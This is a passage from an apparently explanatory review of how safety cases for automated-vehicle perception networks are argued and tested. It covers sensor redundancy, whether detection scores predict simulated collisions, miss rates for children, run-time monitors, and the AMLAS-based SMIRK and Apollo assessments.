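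Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between networks' errors directly, though only on small images of letters, objects and digits. Two networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on objects. Separate training images lowered these to 0.58 and 0.65, while a different architecture made almost no difference. Networks that saw the same three-dimensional digit from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25, which the researchers estimate would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten. These networks made errors on 9% or more of the images, so the figures may not carry over to rare misses by camera and lidar. They do show that separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors.

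Some common causes of failure lie outside the detectors. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence holds reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. Independence fails when software delays the data before the channels combine, or when the calibration that aligns the sensors is wrong but each sensor appears to work. Sensors also don't fully duplicate each other. For example, a car with three lidars and one camera has no backup for reading the colour of a traffic light. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of the number of sensors.

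### The case for separate channels

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), Intel and Mobileye argue that combining camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings, as most developers do, leaves no independence between the sensors. They propose one channel that can drive safely with cameras alone and another that can do so with radar and lidar. Each channel would have a much lower reliability target than the complete car, so testing it would take a feasible number of hours.

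The proposal makes the argument easier to check, because an assessor can measure each channel separately. With a single network that fuses all the sensors, the assessor can use only the direct test. However, each channel must find every pedestrian by itself, whereas a fused network could combine a faint shape in the image with a few lidar echoes.

Phantom objects become more frequent if the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle. According to the paper, phantom braking causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't, and the result is the rear-end collision in ISO 21448's worked example. BMW's requirement that two of three sensors agree reduces phantoms, but it means that a common cause needs to affect only two sensors for the car to miss an obstacle.

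Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, found that testing a multi-sensor system with majority voting is feasible if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Zhao, Banks and colleagues consider it an open problem to derive each channel's target from the target for a pair of channels, because a difficult situation is likely to make both fail.

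Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. If every hour counts as an independent trial, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which equals the hardware target in ISO 26262. Each channel then needs about 30,000 hours of failure-free testing, instead of the 300 million needed to test the pair directly. But if 1% of the failures have a common cause, the pair fails about once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than calculated. A 30,000-hour test would have only a 3% chance of including a common-cause failure.

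## Experiments on test scores, robustness and run-time monitors

No feasible amount of driving can directly confirm a very low failure rate, so a safety case also relies on evidence developers can produce before release. They can score the detector on labelled recordings, compare its results for different people and weather, prove mathematical properties of the network, and test monitors that check it during driving. These methods don't count crashes, so their value depends on how closely their results relate to crashes. Researchers have tested that relationship in several experiments, mostly in simulators.

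### Detection scores and simulated collisions

The usual score for a detector is average precision. Testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and record the recall (the share of real objects found) and the precision (the share of boxes that are correct). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to the accuracy of each box's position, size, heading and speed. Neither score depends on whether an object is in the car's path.

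Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two camera-based driving models with the same prediction error on recordings could drive very differently. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, were the first to measure how well detectors' offline scores predict driving performance. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, for a total of 16 detectors. Each one drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, always with the same tracker and planner.

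In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison for their own score. The score multiplies the share of an object that the box covers, as seen from the car, by a factor that penalises boxes placed too far away. A box that covers 90% of a vehicle and puts it at 11 metres instead of 10 scores about 0.9 × 10/11 = 0.82. There is no penalty for a box that is too close or too large. The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with collisions.

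| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | 0.955 | not tested |
| NDS combined with the coverage score | not tested | 0.925 |
| Average shift of the planned path | 0.770 | not tested |

These correlations are high, and a developer can compute the offline scores in about four minutes, whereas the simulated drives took three days per detector. But the sample is small, because the 16 detectors are really eight pairs. Even if all 16 are treated as independent, the standard formula shows that a measured correlation of 0.903 is compatible with true values from about 0.74 to 0.97, and 0.955 with values from 0.87 to 0.99, so the experiment can't establish that weighting by distance is better. Schreier and colleagues also computed the scores from the same simulated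 drives in which they counted collisions. A manufacturer would have to predict collisions from other recordings, which is harder.

Half of the detectors had only half the training, so the experiment compared weak detectors with strong ones. A manufacturer usually has to choose between two good versions whose scores differ by a fraction of a point, and a correlation over a wide range of scores is little help in making that choice. Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might react to different errors.

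Offline scores predict driving performance less well for networks that plan the driving themselves. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker correlation between offline scores and simulated driving performance than earlier studies had. A score based on the model's own uncertainty improved the correlation by just over 13%.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

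A detector's score can stay high while the car heads for a collision. In one scene in *EPSM* (2025), the detector misses a car approaching from the left at an intersection. Over 28 frames, the usual F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects. A score that weights errors by danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04. This one illustrative scene doesn't show how often the two scores differ this much.

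Liao and colleagues show that the choice of score can change which network a developer would release. They trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that still outputs boxes, with an added measure that gives more weight to the near side of each object. The share of planned paths that hit a recorded road user fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who went by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. The collision counts are small, roughly seven frames against five out of about 6,000 test frames. Averaging over ten training runs makes the figures more reliable, but the recorded road users couldn't react to the car.

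Liao and colleagues also tried to convert a score into crashes at an intersection where roadside sensors help the cars. They assumed a correlation of −0.8 between the score and the number of collisions, with standard deviations of 5 points and √5.48 ≈ 2.3 collisions a year. Each additional point would then prevent 0.8 × 2.3 / 5 ≈ 0.37 collisions a year, so an improvement of 7.5 points would cut the yearly total from 5.5 to 2.7. However, 2.3 is the chance variation from year to year at one intersection, which is unrelated to the difference between good and bad detectors. By the same formula, an intersection with four times as many collisions would see only half the percentage reduction. The researchers describe their assumptions as strong and call for closed-loop simulation and field studies.

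Rankings can also change with the data. Kaul and colleagues compared two lidar-only systems by the total loss of speed that their phantom cars would cause. On nuScenes, the first system produced about a tenth fewer phantoms than the second, but they lasted longer and would cause a greater total loss of speed, 60,242 metres per second against 39,955. On Argoverse 2, the order reversed, with 5,315 for the first system and 12,025 for the second.

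The most direct method is to check whether an error changes what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a braking controller that assigns each object a braking demand and acts on the most urgent one. Suppose gentle braking starts at a demand of 1 m/s² and hard braking at 4 m/s². If a car ahead has a demand of 2.5 m/s², missing a second car with a demand of 2 m/s² changes nothing, but missing one that cuts in with a demand of 5 m/s² makes the automated car brake too gently.

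The researchers place imaginary objects at many positions around the car and record the positions where an object would change the car's action. For braking, these positions form a corridor ahead that depends on the car's speed. Their system first analyses the whole image at low resolution, then runs a better detector only on the parts that matter for the action. On three data sets, in about 98% of frames, it chose the same action as the better detector running on the whole image, using about a quarter of the pixels.

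The method shows testers which missed objects matter. But the 98% figure measures agreement with another detector, so a pedestrian missed by both counts as a success. The planner-based score also did worst in the table above, perhaps because averaging over all frames gives little weight to the few dangerous ones.

### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

An average miss rate also hides differences between groups of pedestrians. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled pedestrians by age and gender. One of the four data sets also had skin tone labels. The study included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely occluded, so these were relatively easy cases to detect.

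| Average miss rate of the eight detectors | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% |

Better detectors still missed children more often than adults. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, while PRNet, the weakest detector, missed 45% and 61%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to size, since children take up fewer pixels. But a child at the same distance as an adult is in just as much danger, so a safety case still needs a separate limit on the miss rate for children.

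Children made up only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, so halving their miss rate would lower the overall miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The results for children at night are uncertain. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 71 children, which suggests a sample of 71 and a margin of error of about 11 points either way for a single detector near the average. The gap between children and adults is much larger than that margin.

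The average difference by skin tone was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the difference was significant for three of them. An earlier American study found lower precision for darker skin, so the direction of the difference seems to depend on the detector and the data. Li and colleagues' test data included only 789 dark-skinned people, all from one data set. The detectors missed men and women at similar rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

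*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors, including YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. When a parked car or another object hid a lower-body joint, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors missed people seen from the side, such as those crossing in front of the car, more often than people facing it (by 3 points) or walking away from it (by 6.3 points). Standing with the legs together added 6.8 points to the miss rate.

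The study also shows how much a miss rate depends on the confidence threshold.

| Miss rate at a threshold of | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| YOLOv12-S, trained further on pedestrians | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% |
| YOLOv12-S, general version | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

A company could truthfully report a miss rate of 1.2% for a detector that misses 10.8% at another setting. To choose a threshold, the company would need the number of phantom pedestrians at each one, which the table does not give. The test used both the training and validation images of the EuroCity Persons collection. Cascade R-CNN had learned from several large data sets before its final training, so an assessor should check that EuroCity Persons was not among them.

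### Simulated weather and failed sensors

Bad weather is hard to study on real images because few of them show it. Among the images that Li and colleagues sorted by weather, 277 showed rain, 3,800 did not, and it was unclear whether another 1,856 did. Fog and snow were too rare to analyse.

Researchers test robustness by adding weather and sensor defects to recordings that already have labels. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the KITTI-C and nuScenes-C benchmarks, which apply 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data at five levels of severity. The published result is usually an average over all of them. If a detector kept its full score under 26 corruptions and failed completely under the other one, its average would drop by less than 4%, so a safety case needs the worst result as well as the average.

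In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) switched off the lidar input of three detectors that fuse camera and lidar data. The detectors' mAP fell to 0.0 even though all the cameras still worked. Losing the cameras reduced mAP less. The networks had learned to rely on lidar for positions, and part of their camera processing also needed lidar data to place image features on the map.

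Zhang and colleagues added a camera path that works without lidar, and removed one of the sensors from half of the training examples. With the lidar off, the best modified detector reached an mAP of 34.7. This is far below what such detectors reach with both sensors, but it gives the car some detections to use while it pulls over. Performance with both sensors also improved, by up to 1.4 points. A safety case that claims the cameras back up the lidar should therefore include tests of the network with the lidar off.

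The simulated weather is less convincing. The study's simulated rain removes lidar points at random, while real spray hides whole regions behind a truck. Simulated night leaves the lidar data unchanged, so it cannot reveal a lidar weakness that is more common at night. Engineers have good reason to investigate a network that fails in simulated fog, but they still need recordings in real fog for one that passes.

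### Road surfaces and unknown obstacles

Finding the drivable area raises a different testing problem, because the dangerous object may not belong to any of the network's classes. Benchmarks such as Lost and Found, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan contain images with unexpected objects on the road, some real and some pasted in. The network gives each pixel a score for how unusual it looks. Testers often set a threshold on this score so that the network flags 95% of obstacle pixels, then count how many ordinary pixels it flags by mistake.

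If a test contains a nearby pallet of 19,000 pixels and a distant brick of 500, a network that finds the pallet and misses the brick has flagged 97% of the obstacle pixels, so it passes the 95% mark. If ordinary road fills 600,000 pixels and the network wrongly flags 1% of them, the false detections cover 6,000 pixels, twelve times the size of the brick. Scattered over the image, they would do little harm, but in one patch they would look like an obstacle. SegmentMeIfYouCan also counts whole objects, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

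A wet road reflects much of a lidar's laser light away from the car. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) compares a reference network with other networks that label every lidar point, under simulated fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and other defects. The best of the other networks had 103.7% of the reference network's error, so none was more robust than the reference. Sensor problems, such as interference between lidars or a change of lidar model, remained particularly difficult.

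These tests measure whether a network still recognises a wet road as road. For standing water, the car also needs to know the depth, which the labels do not record, so a network could score 100% and still send the car into a flooded underpass. Roadworks cause a similar problem. The nuScenes labels count a surface as drivable if a car could physically drive on it, whatever the traffic rules, so a lane closed by cones is still labelled drivable. Detection scores measure whether a network finds each cone, not whether it works out that a row of cones closes the lane. A manufacturer has to relabel such scenes before any score on them can count as evidence that the car stays out of closed lanes.

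### What a proof about a network covers

Tests on images leave gaps between the images, and formal verification tries to close some of them with a mathematical proof. The most common property is local robustness. For a network F, an image I and a small number ε, the proof shows that

F(I′) = F(I) for every image I′ whose values each differ from those of I by at most ε.

A simple method computes the lowest and highest value that each unit can take over a range of inputs. The example on code coverage used a layer of two units with the input (1, 2). If each input may vary by 0.1, the first sum, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so it is always negative and the first unit always outputs zero. The second sum, 0.5·x₁ + x₂, lies between 2.35 and 2.65. The calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no set of tests could do.

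If the inputs may vary by 0.6, the first sum lies between −2.2 and 0.2. The unit may then output zero or a positive number, and an exact proof has to consider both cases. With 30 such units there can be 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and a perception network has far more than 30 units. Verification tools save work by using rougher bounds, but then they may fail to prove a property that is true. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) consider these methods valuable where feasible, but too limited in scale and in the properties they can express for networks in production.

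Even a successful proof does not show that the network detects pedestrians in general, because it covers only tiny changes to one image. When a person takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by much more than ε. The proof also does not establish that the original answer was right. If the network misses the person in I, the proof shows that it also misses them in the slightly changed versions of I. The general claim cannot be written as a formula for a tool to check, because nobody can define "pedestrian" mathematically.

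Researchers can prove more about the simpler parts around the network. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that their two-stage system chooses the same action as the better detector would, under four conditions. The braking controller exactly meets the two conditions on the planner. The two conditions on images are that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, and that the crops contain every object that could change the action. Real images meet these only approximately, and the system doesn't check them while driving. When the researchers idealised both image conditions, agreement rose from about 98% to between 99.7% and 99.9%, so most of the disagreements occurred because real images didn't fully meet those conditions.

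### Scoring a monitor by the errors it catches

If nobody can prove that a network is right, a run-time monitor may still detect when it is wrong. Pavlitska and colleagues list three kinds of monitor among the treatments for a network's weaknesses, but do not test them. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data, uncertainty estimation flags outputs with high estimated uncertainty, and plausibility checks flag outputs that break a rule, such as a car floating in the air.

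A safety case needs to show what share of harmful perception errors a run-time monitor catches in time and how many needless interventions it causes. Researchers usually score out-of-distribution detectors by how well they separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which doesn't measure either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the perception network misses a pedestrian in 20 images, 5 of them unfamiliar and 15 familiar. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images gets a perfect score, but it catches only 5 of the 20 misses (25%) and raises 95 alarms on images where the network missed no pedestrian.

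Uncertainty estimates have a similar limitation because they are usually attached to a detected box, and a missed pedestrian has no box. They can help the car reject false detections, but Patel and Jung's experiment showed that this may also discard most of the correct boxes. Engineers also can't simply use a fusion network's internal values as a warning. Zhang and colleagues' detector calculates how much to rely on its two camera paths, but they warn that this number isn't a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability.

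Yang and Wang tested a monitor that checks whether a detector's output is consistent over time. Any object the network has classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They wrote this rule in a formal logic for signals over time and generated the monitor program from it. The monitor needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. They tested it with the YOLOv4 detector in the CARLA simulator. In 100 ordinary scenarios, it raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures.

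The sample allows a true catch rate as low as 79%, and the result is worth even less because at least one of the failures was probably harmless. In that case, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but the network never lost the person, and an ordinary tracker would have bridged the gap. The monitor was useful in another case, where glare hid a person for 12 frames and the monitor detected the failure because it had been tracking them.

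Both failures that the monitor missed involved a pedestrian labelled as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue, but the car could check this rule only if it already knew which objects were real pedestrians, which is what the detector is meant to determine. The rule also does not cover people whom the network never detects, since it applies only to objects already classified as pedestrians, and these lasting misses matter most for the crash rate.

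### The price of false alarms

The figures from this experiment can help estimate the harm a monitor does by braking needlessly. Suppose, for illustration, that one pedestrian encounter in 100 is as difficult as the difficult scenarios, that one caught failure in 100 would otherwise have led to a collision, and that one needless braking in 1,000 causes another car to hit this one from behind. If the car meets a million pedestrians, the detector fails in 31% of the 10,000 difficult encounters, and the monitor catches 2,900 of these 3,100 failures.

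The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. From this, Yang and Wang calculate with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6%. The table compares that upper limit with a rate of 0.1% over the 990,000 ordinary encounters.

| | False alarms in 3.6% of ordinary encounters | False alarms in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Needless braking | 35,640 times | 990 times |
| Time between needless brakings, at ten encounters an hour | 2.8 hours | 101 hours |
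| Needless brakings per caught failure | 12 | 0.3 |
| Collisions with pedestrians prevented | 29 | 29 |
| Rear-end collisions caused | 36 | 1 |

At the upper limit the monitor causes more collisions than it prevents, although hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than being hit from behind. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 2.9%, so a test with 100 ordinary scenarios can't show whether it prevents more collisions than it causes. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 ordinary scenarios without a false alarm. If difficult encounters are ten times rarer, the monitor prevents only about three collisions, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.3%.

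A monitor can respond by slowing the car slightly instead of braking hard. A false alarm then does less harm, but the response may also give less protection when the monitor catches a real failure. The manufacturer has to test the monitor and its response together, in ordinary driving as well as in hard cases. Yang and Wang do not report how often the monitor raised an alarm in the 69 difficult scenarios that the detector handled correctly, where false alarms are most likely.

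### From the test track to the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested the emergency brakes of three cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) with a pedestrian dummy that crossed the track at a right angle, both without street lighting and with two levels of it. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, which help human drivers see people at night. These are driver-assistance systems, which have fewer sensors than a driverless car.

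The testers controlled the speed, the light and the clothing, so the results are good evidence that the weakness exists and depends on what the pedestrian wears. An engineer can repeat the test after a fix to see whether the weakness has gone. The 84% and 88% are not crash rates, which would also depend on how often people in such clothing cross dark roads in front of these cars, at what speeds, and how often the driver brakes first.

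Crash records also show that averages can mislead. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that emergency braking for pedestrians has reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports from the same research that the effect is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

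## Trial safety cases and interviews with engineers

A safety case has to combine test scores, monitors and track tests into one argument that connects the vehicle's risk to the network. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. Most public attempts come from researchers working with simulators or open-source software, and these attempts show which steps engineers can already support and which they still have to assume.

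### An outline with four blanks

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, sketched an argument for a camera network that detects objects in a self-driving car. Their top claim is that the remaining risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies is acceptable. It rests on five claims about the network:

- Its training data reflect a well-defined environment.
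- It keeps working when that environment changes, for example because other drivers adapt to automated cars.
- It behaves consistently in critical situations, so a change that people can't see does not alter its answer.
- It tolerates differences between the training computer and the car, such as different image filters.
- It tolerates changes to the vehicle, such as a new lens or a camera mounted at another height.

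The claim about changes to the vehicle also covers updates. A new version must safely handle every situation that the old one did, even if its average performance is better.

The argument needs a requirement on the detector, but the paper offers only a template that leaves four values blank: how far away the detector must find people, how precisely it must place them to the left or right, how often it may miss someone, and how often it may report someone who isn't there. The paper also explicitly assumes that the chosen type of network can meet the requirement if engineers give it the right data and parameters. An assessor would want evidence for that assumption more than for anything else in the outline, and the paper warns against reading the example as a complete safety case. A follow-up, *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and Hawkins,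 2019), examines how far an assessor can trust the performance evidence.

KI Absicherung, a German research project that Volkswagen led from 2019 to 2022, worked on the same argument for pedestrian detection, largely with synthetic images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (2022), a chapter in a book from the project, combines several methods to estimate a network's overall performance and to reduce the effect of its weaknesses during design and operation. It still treats deriving acceptance criteria as an open challenge, five years after the Bosch outline left its four values blank.

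### AMLAS in six stages

The University of York developed a more detailed method, AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a template in Goal Structuring Notation that engineers fill in. The complete process produces 34 documents. If a late stage reveals a problem, the engineers return to an earlier one.

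The fullest public application of AMLAS is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that a Swedish group of researchers and engineering firms built for a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the software, the images and the whole safety case for its machine-learning component. They believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

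| Stage | Task under AMLAS | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the network must meet, allowing for other sensors and a human driver | Required braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into measurable limits on performance and robustness, then validate them by review or simulation | Set limits on misses, false detections and position errors, and held a formal inspection of the document |
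| 3. Data | Specify data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and build separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Wrote scripts that generated 185 GB of labelled images |
| 4. Learning | Train a network, justify its type and settings, and test it on the internal set | Trained a small version of the YOLOv5 detector |
| 5. Verification | Test the network on data that never influenced its development, with testers independent of the developers | Had engineers from another firm test it on 208,884 images |
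| 6. Deployment | Install the network, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and plan for its known errors | Ran 38 scripted scenarios and randomly altered copies of them |

In stage 2, engineers have to turn an everyday description into something they can measure. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position" and derive a rule that none of the detector's boxes may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

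AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input to stage 1 rather than setting it. The method suggests basing it on a comparison with an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. The stage 1 template then records an explicit assumption that the requirements passed to the network are correct. Someone else has to justify that assumption in the safety case for the whole vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this boundary, but a company that completes all six stages has still not shown that its limit on missed detections is strict enough.

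### An emergency brake on an empty road

SMIRK assists a driver, who remains responsible. A radar detects objects ahead, and when a collision is less than four seconds away, the YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a guard checks whether the detection resembles the training data, and simple rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in the air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

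The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line. The team chose 80 metres as the range for most of its limits, close to the 78 metres the car covers in four seconds at 70 km/h.

The simulator provided eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure crossed or walked along the road in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The training images contained only three of the figures, two men and a woman, all in everyday or business clothes. For verification the team held out a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. This is a tougher test than reusing the training figures, because the detector can't pass by overfitting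 to them. But the 202,712 verification images with a pedestrian show only three people.

### Six requirements, almost met

The table shows the verification results for four of the six performance limits. The detector met the other two more easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres against a limit of 50, and it was fast enough.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
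|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of images, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses as a share of images, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version of the system meets all six requirements as written. The detector produces too many false detections without the guard, and adding the guard still leaves the system short of the requirement that in 99% of five-frame sequences the detector must not miss a pedestrian more than once. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the guard meets every requirement, but that is true only under the looser limit in the last row, where the test report allows 3% of sequences to fail.

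The team counts a detection as false if its box scores below 0.5 on the standard measure of overlap with the true box. About half of the 330 false detections within 80 metres were children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right. The rest were pyramids. The team had set the confidence threshold to give a false-detection rate of 0.1% on development images, but the rate was two to four times higher on images with new figures and shapes.

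The limits have a weaker basis than the test results. The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, which gives it as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues say that they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests, but they did not derive it from a crash rate. The limits are also inconsistent with each other. If a detector missed 7% of frames independently, as the second row permits, 4.2% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses, which exceeds both versions of the limit in the last row. A derivation like the ISCaP template of Salay and colleagues would have tied the limits to each other and to a crash limit.

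### The guard and the road worker

SMIRK's guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It learns this from the training images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly. When the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as out of distribution and does not brake.

The guard rejected all the plain shapes, as its designers intended, but it also rejected people. Within 80 metres, misses rose from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses happened within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to react. The results for the three figures, over all distances, show which people it rejected.

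| Figure (about 67,600 images each) | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the extra misses. The detector found him almost every time, but the guard then discarded the detection, probably because his work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore. Each figure appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, so the system with the guard misses the road worker in about 9% of them. This is above the 7% limit, although the average is only 3.2%. Borg and colleagues repeated the check against the limits for children, the figure with the most misses overall, and children passed. They did not report this check for the road worker.

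Of the 4,329 missed images of children, 4,035 showed a child more than 80 metres away, where a child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres the system missed 294 images of children, or 0.6%. The detector missed 16% of people at the edge of the image, partly outside the camera's view, and 22% when used with the guard.

SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the guard wrongly rejects a person in one frame, the car ignores that person for the rest of the encounter. The rule suits scenes with one object, but it turns a brief error into a lasting miss, the kind that matters most for crashes. No collision occurred in the four scripted scenarios with the road worker.

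The guard has other limits. It examines only the part of the image around a reported box, so it can't notice a pedestrian the detector missed. An earlier version that examined the whole image showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog but could not tell shapes from people. The guard's results were so unreliable within 10 metres that the team switched it off at that range. Most importantly, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver when a detection is doubtful. The team's hazard analysis supports this, since a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do little about sudden braking for a pedestrian who isn't there. A driverless car has nobody to take over the braking, so its designers could not reuse this part of the argument.

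### The system tests and their limits

To test the whole system, the team identified 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction, and chose 25 that together cover every pair of values at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided the pedestrian in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with plain shapes.

In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second towards a person running at it from 20 metres away, and hit them at 15.99. Hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so the car had barely begun to slow, yet the log records no delay between the radar's alarm and the braking. The paper does not explain this, and an assessor of a real car would insist on an explanation.

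Twenty-five successful detections also prove little about the miss rate. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, having no misses in 25 would rule out only miss rates above 11%.

Borg and colleagues name several limits of their work. The simulated scenes contained only scripted objects, so the detector never encountered the signs, animals and bushes that a real one has to ignore. It learned to tell pedestrians from plain shapes only after the team added images of cylinders. All pedestrians had the same radar signature and all shapes shared another, very simple one, and the team accepts that better signatures might have changed the results. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but the stages on data and deployment to change the most.

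The industrial partners were highly reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the records of which partner had done what. This is understandable for a research demonstrator, but a manufacturer's safety case loses much of its value if nobody can find out who approved a claim.

### Apollo and a safety analysis after the fact

SMIRK's developers knew from an early stage that they would have to write a safety case. Kochanthara and colleagues instead assessed existing software, the perception system of Apollo 7.0, for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway. Apollo is open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Their published data set, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), documents the steps. They described the road, carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and set safety goals for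 the vehicle. They then used fault trees to derive goals for individual components, and from these wrote separate requirements for conventional software and for machine learning. Finally, they searched Apollo's code and documents for design decisions that fulfil each requirement and recorded a verdict with reasons.

The article they published in 2024 lists 58 requirements, of which Apollo's design fulfils 38. It fulfils all of those on conventional software but fails 20 of those on machine learning, which is most of them. Salay and colleagues had predicted this split from the text of ISO 26262, and the article shows it in real perception code.

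A design review checks whether a safeguard exists, not how well it works, so Apollo could meet a requirement for a plausibility check with one that catches few errors. Some of the 20 gaps may also reflect missing documents, since outsiders can only assess what a project has made public. The result therefore can't be converted into a miss rate, and it applies to one version of the software.

### Writing the argument from the start

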